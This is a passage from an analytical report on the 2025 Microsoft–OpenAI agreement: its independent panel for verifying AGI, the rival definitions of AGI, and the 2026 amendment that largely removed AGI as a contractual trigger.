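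By June 2026 Microsoft had its own frontier models, which Sweezy (2026) presented in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* as a way to compete directly with OpenAI. Microsoft was also buying from OpenAI's competitors. It was already offering Anthropic's Claude in Microsoft 365 when it signed the October agreement, as Nolan noted.

### What OpenAI got

OpenAI's main gain was the restructuring. With Microsoft's support and no objection from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it could issue ordinary shares and collect the money that investors had made conditional on the change. The nonprofit kept control of the new company.

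OpenAI also got more freedom to choose its partners. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply any new computing capacity OpenAI needed. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies, although any offered through an API still had to run on Azure. It could serve US national security customers through any cloud. It could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met undisclosed capability criteria.

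Microsoft probably lost little by giving up its right of first refusal. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst whom Nolan quoted, called it a "major concession" but added that Microsoft had been struggling to supply enough computing anyway. Hood also said on the earnings call that Microsoft had been short of capacity for many quarters and expected to remain so until at least the end of its fiscal year in June 2026.

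In return, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, about ten times its annualized revenue in spring 2026. The companies did not say how many years OpenAI had to spend the money. For comparison, Microsoft reported that all its commercial customers had contracted for $392 billion of products and services that it had not yet delivered, excluding the new commitment.

One analyst on the call asked how Microsoft judged whether AI companies could keep promises of this size. Nadella answered that Microsoft was designing its data centres so that other customers could use them. Hood added that Microsoft did not need to install the chips for a large contract until the work began, which gave it time to check on the customer.

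OpenAI soon became one of Microsoft's largest sources of revenue. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that the figure for the following quarter alone was $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue.

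## How the panel was to verify AGI, and what became of it

OpenAI and Microsoft described the panel's procedure in one sentence of their October 2025 announcement. After OpenAI declared AGI, the declaration would be "verified by an independent expert panel".

The panel could only confirm or reject a claim of AGI that OpenAI had made. OpenAI no longer decided alone whether it had reached AGI, but it still controlled the timing. It could wait until its evidence was strong or the revenue share had grown large enough to justify a dispute, or it could make no claim at all. If OpenAI had built AGI and used it only internally, the published terms gave neither Microsoft nor the panel a way to raise the question.

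The companies left out almost everything else:

- who would sit on the panel, and who would appoint them
- what criteria they would apply, and how certain they would have to be
- whether they could test unreleased models
- how long they would have to decide
- whether the losing company could appeal

When Field (2025) asked OpenAI for *OpenAI has an AGI problem* how it and Microsoft would pick the experts, the company declined to say. On a podcast released on 31 October 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner told Altman and Nadella that, as he understood it, the two companies would jointly choose a "jury" that would rule fairly quickly. Neither man corrected him in the transcript in Sharma's *Satya Nadella and Sam Altman Jointly Address Key Issues*. The newsletter writer Alex Heath, however, described a panel chosen by OpenAI in Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*. Gerstner's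 version is more plausible, because Microsoft would have gained little from replacing OpenAI's board with a panel that OpenAI picked.

Little more has come out since. The Musk trial made the 2019 contract public, but that contract is six years older than the panel. The announcement that Microsoft filed with the securities regulator contains the same single sentence. OpenAI might have to describe its main contracts when it sells shares to the public, but its June 2026 filing for an initial public offering was confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The companies had already amended the agreement again by then, so even a public version of the filing may contain little about the panel.

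### What the check would have needed

Independent experts would have been hard to find. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for AI companies, own shares in them or depend on them for research funding. Employees of competitors would also have had a conflict of interest, since Google and Amazon stood to gain if verification ended Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API. OpenAI and Microsoft would have needed rules on panelists' shareholdings, past employment and future jobs.

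In November 2026, OpenAI described a pilot in which four outside organisations, including the evaluation group METR, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, cool-off periods, disputes and publication. OpenAI and Microsoft published no comparable rules for the AGI panel, where far more money was at stake.

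The expertise the panel needed depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, a panel of only machine-learning researchers would have been a poor choice. They could judge how a model works, but they would need labour economists to say which work is valuable, and people from many occupations to say whether the model does it well.

"Verify" could mean anything from reading a report by OpenAI to months of testing. A serious check would have required access to the model, tasks OpenAI had not seen in advance, and human workers for comparison. It would also have required a pass mark, because a system that scored better than people at 51 percent of valuable work would satisfy the word "most", but measurement error could easily account for so small a margin.

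### Expert determination or arbitration?

Companies often let an outside specialist settle a technical question, which lawyers call expert determination. When one company buys another, for example, an accountant may decide how much cash the acquired company held on the day of the sale. The expert answers a narrow question, usually without a formal hearing, and can rely on their own knowledge. Courts generally hold both sides to the answer unless the expert was dishonest, made an obvious error or answered a different question from the one in the contract.

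Arbitration is closer to a private trial. Each side presents evidence and arguments, the arbitrators can rule on law as well as fact, and courts in most countries will enforce their decision.

Neither company has said which of these applied to the panel. The phrase "expert panel" is weak evidence for expert determination. The choice would have mattered because some of the hardest questions about AGI are questions about what the contract means rather than technical ones, such as whether "most economically valuable work" means most jobs, most wages or most kinds of task. Experts can test whether a model does a bookkeeper's job, but under expert determination, a company that disliked their reading of the contract could have asked a court to overrule it. Arbitrators could have settled both kinds of question. Heath thought the panel "seemed like a recipe for a nasty lawsuit", and he was probably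 right if it used expert determination.

### A hard case: the systems of late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous conjectures and could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If OpenAI had declared AGI based on such a system while the panel was still in place, the panel would have had to verify the claim.

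The panel would first have had to decide whether "work" in the charter's definition includes physical jobs such as nursing, cooking and building. If it does, a system that only operates computers would probably fail. If it doesn't, the result depends on how well the system does ordinary office and freelance work, and skill at mathematics is a poor guide to that. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three months later the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The best agent did so for 2.5 percent of the projects.

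Agents have improved so much since then that the panel would have needed a new measurement. It could have asked for Astra's score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch materials, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* called "an odd omission", given what Brockman was saying about the model.

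OpenAI would have had a better chance under the 2023 profit test, which required systems capable of generating about $100 billion in total profits. CBS News put the company's value at $852 billion, and investors would be unlikely to pay that much for a company they expected to earn only $100 billion over its lifetime. Microsoft would have answered that those investors were counting on future models, while the test covered only systems OpenAI had already developed. A model that competitors overtake within a year has little time to earn $100 billion after costs.

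Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a very different measure in *A Definition of AGI*, published the same month as the companies' agreement. They compare an AI system with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored just under 60 percent. It had full marks for mathematics, so proving a famous conjecture would not have raised its score. But it scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a later system with the same weakness could reach 90 percent at most. To meet this definition, OpenAI would have had to show that its system could learn on the job and remember what it had learned weeks later.

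Nadella's test is the easiest to apply. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that the real benchmark was the world economy growing by 10 percent a year. It has recently grown by around 3 percent, so the systems of late 2026 fail. Even a system that deserved to pass might fail for years while businesses worked out how to use it. There is no public evidence that this test was ever in the contract, but it shows how high a standard Microsoft's chief executive set.

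The panel could plausibly have judged the same system to be AGI under the profit test but not under Nadella's, and it could have argued for months over the charter's definition. If the companies had left the criterion open until OpenAI declared AGI, each would have known by then which one favoured it. The choice of panel members would have nearly determined the verdict, because a growth economist and a mathematician would probably look for different evidence.

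The contract contained a definition of AGI, since the companies referred to one in February 2026. If the definition still used the 2019 wording, it would have ruled out Nadella's test but settled little else. The panel would also have needed a list of jobs, a standard of human performance and a pass mark, all agreed before anyone knew how OpenAI's system would score.

### Was the panel a good idea?

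The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* argued that AGI, once a scientific milestone, had become "a bargaining chip", a label that two companies could apply or withdraw when it suited them. Field was more sympathetic, pointing out that a declaration of AGI could move financial markets, so it made little sense for one company to issue it without outside input. She thought the important question was who would choose the experts.

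The Decoder's complaint fits the 2019 clause better than the panel. AGI had been a contract term for six years by then, and OpenAI's board had been able to declare it without asking anyone. Even a flawed panel would have made that harder. The complaint is stronger as a warning about how people would have understood the panel's finding. Two companies may define a word however they like in their own contract, but journalists would have reported that independent experts had confirmed AGI, and few readers would have known that the experts were applying a private definition the companies had negotiated.

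Altman and Nadella did not seem very attached to the concept of AGI. On the podcast, Gerstner asked whether they worried about having to convene the panel within two or three years, given that Altman sounded more optimistic about AGI than Nadella. Altman accused Gerstner of trying to stir up drama between the two. He said it was right to have a process and that he expected the technology to take some surprising turns. Nadella agreed, and said the real aim was to get ever more capable AI into people's hands. Altman added that even if OpenAI achieved superintelligence the next day, it would still want Microsoft's help distributing its products. Neither defined AGI or gave a date for it.

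Altman had been blunter three days earlier, on the day of the agreement. He called the term AGI "hugely overloaded" and said it was more useful to set a specific goal, which for OpenAI was "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A panel could have checked a goal like that more easily than AGI, provided OpenAI first specified what such a researcher had to be able to do.

### From the February statement to the April amendment

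The panel's terms were still in place on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their agreement had not changed and that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft nevertheless "made some noises about disputing" the Amazon deal, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, but did not sue.

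Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the agreement. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud, though they would normally appear on Azure first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share.

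After this, reaching AGI would trigger very little. Microsoft's exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive hold on the API had both ended without AGI being reached, and OpenAI's payments now had a fixed final year. Willison concluded that the clause was dead "as far as I can tell". Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, went further and wrote that "there's no independent panel" any more. Directions on Microsoft also treated the AGI condition as gone, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) more cautiously called the wording "an apparent reference" to the clause.

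They were all interpreting a short announcement that does not mention the panel. Nor does it mention Microsoft's rights to research IP, which a verdict from the panel could have cut short. The companies may have ended those rights early or given them a fixed end date. If they left that term alone, the panel's one remaining job is to decide whether Microsoft loses those rights before 2031. There is the same uncertainty about the compute thresholds on models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's IP, because they applied until someone declared AGI.

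The best evidence that AGI no longer matters to the contract came in September 2026 from Brockman, by then OpenAI's president. He said at a press briefing that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a report from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Brockman speaks for one of the parties, so his statement is stronger evidence than an outsider's reading. But it was a brief answer to a reporter, and he may not have been thinking about research IP.

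The announcement also did not give the size of the cap on OpenAI's payments. The Information reported a cap of $38 billion in May 2026, on the day Nadella testified at the Musk trial. GeekWire included the figure in its story about the testimony, crediting The Information. At a 20 percent share, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue. The cap limits what Microsoft can earn if OpenAI grows quickly, but in return, achieving AGI can no longer end the payments early.

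Heath thought OpenAI had an easy choice, because access to more computing through companies such as Amazon was "clearly worth more than whatever AGI meant". The companies said the amendment gave them "greater predictability". This helped both, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and neither company's investors could easily value a payment that might stop whenever a panel with unknown members and criteria reached a verdict.

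The technology journalist Steven Levy had argued for keeping the clause because it would make companies with a financial stake in AGI work out what they meant by it. The record up to April 2026 only partly supports him. The clause did push OpenAI and Microsoft to write definitions, but they kept the profit test secret until it leaked and never published the criteria for the panel. The public learned the wording of the 2019 definition only because Musk sued.

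Events in September gave Levy's argument more support. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman said at the Astra briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A year earlier, such a remark from OpenAI's president would have drawn a response from Microsoft's lawyers, but he could now welcome reporters to "the AGI era" without having to prove anything. As of early December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have formally declared AGI, and neither company has announced a panel or another amendment.
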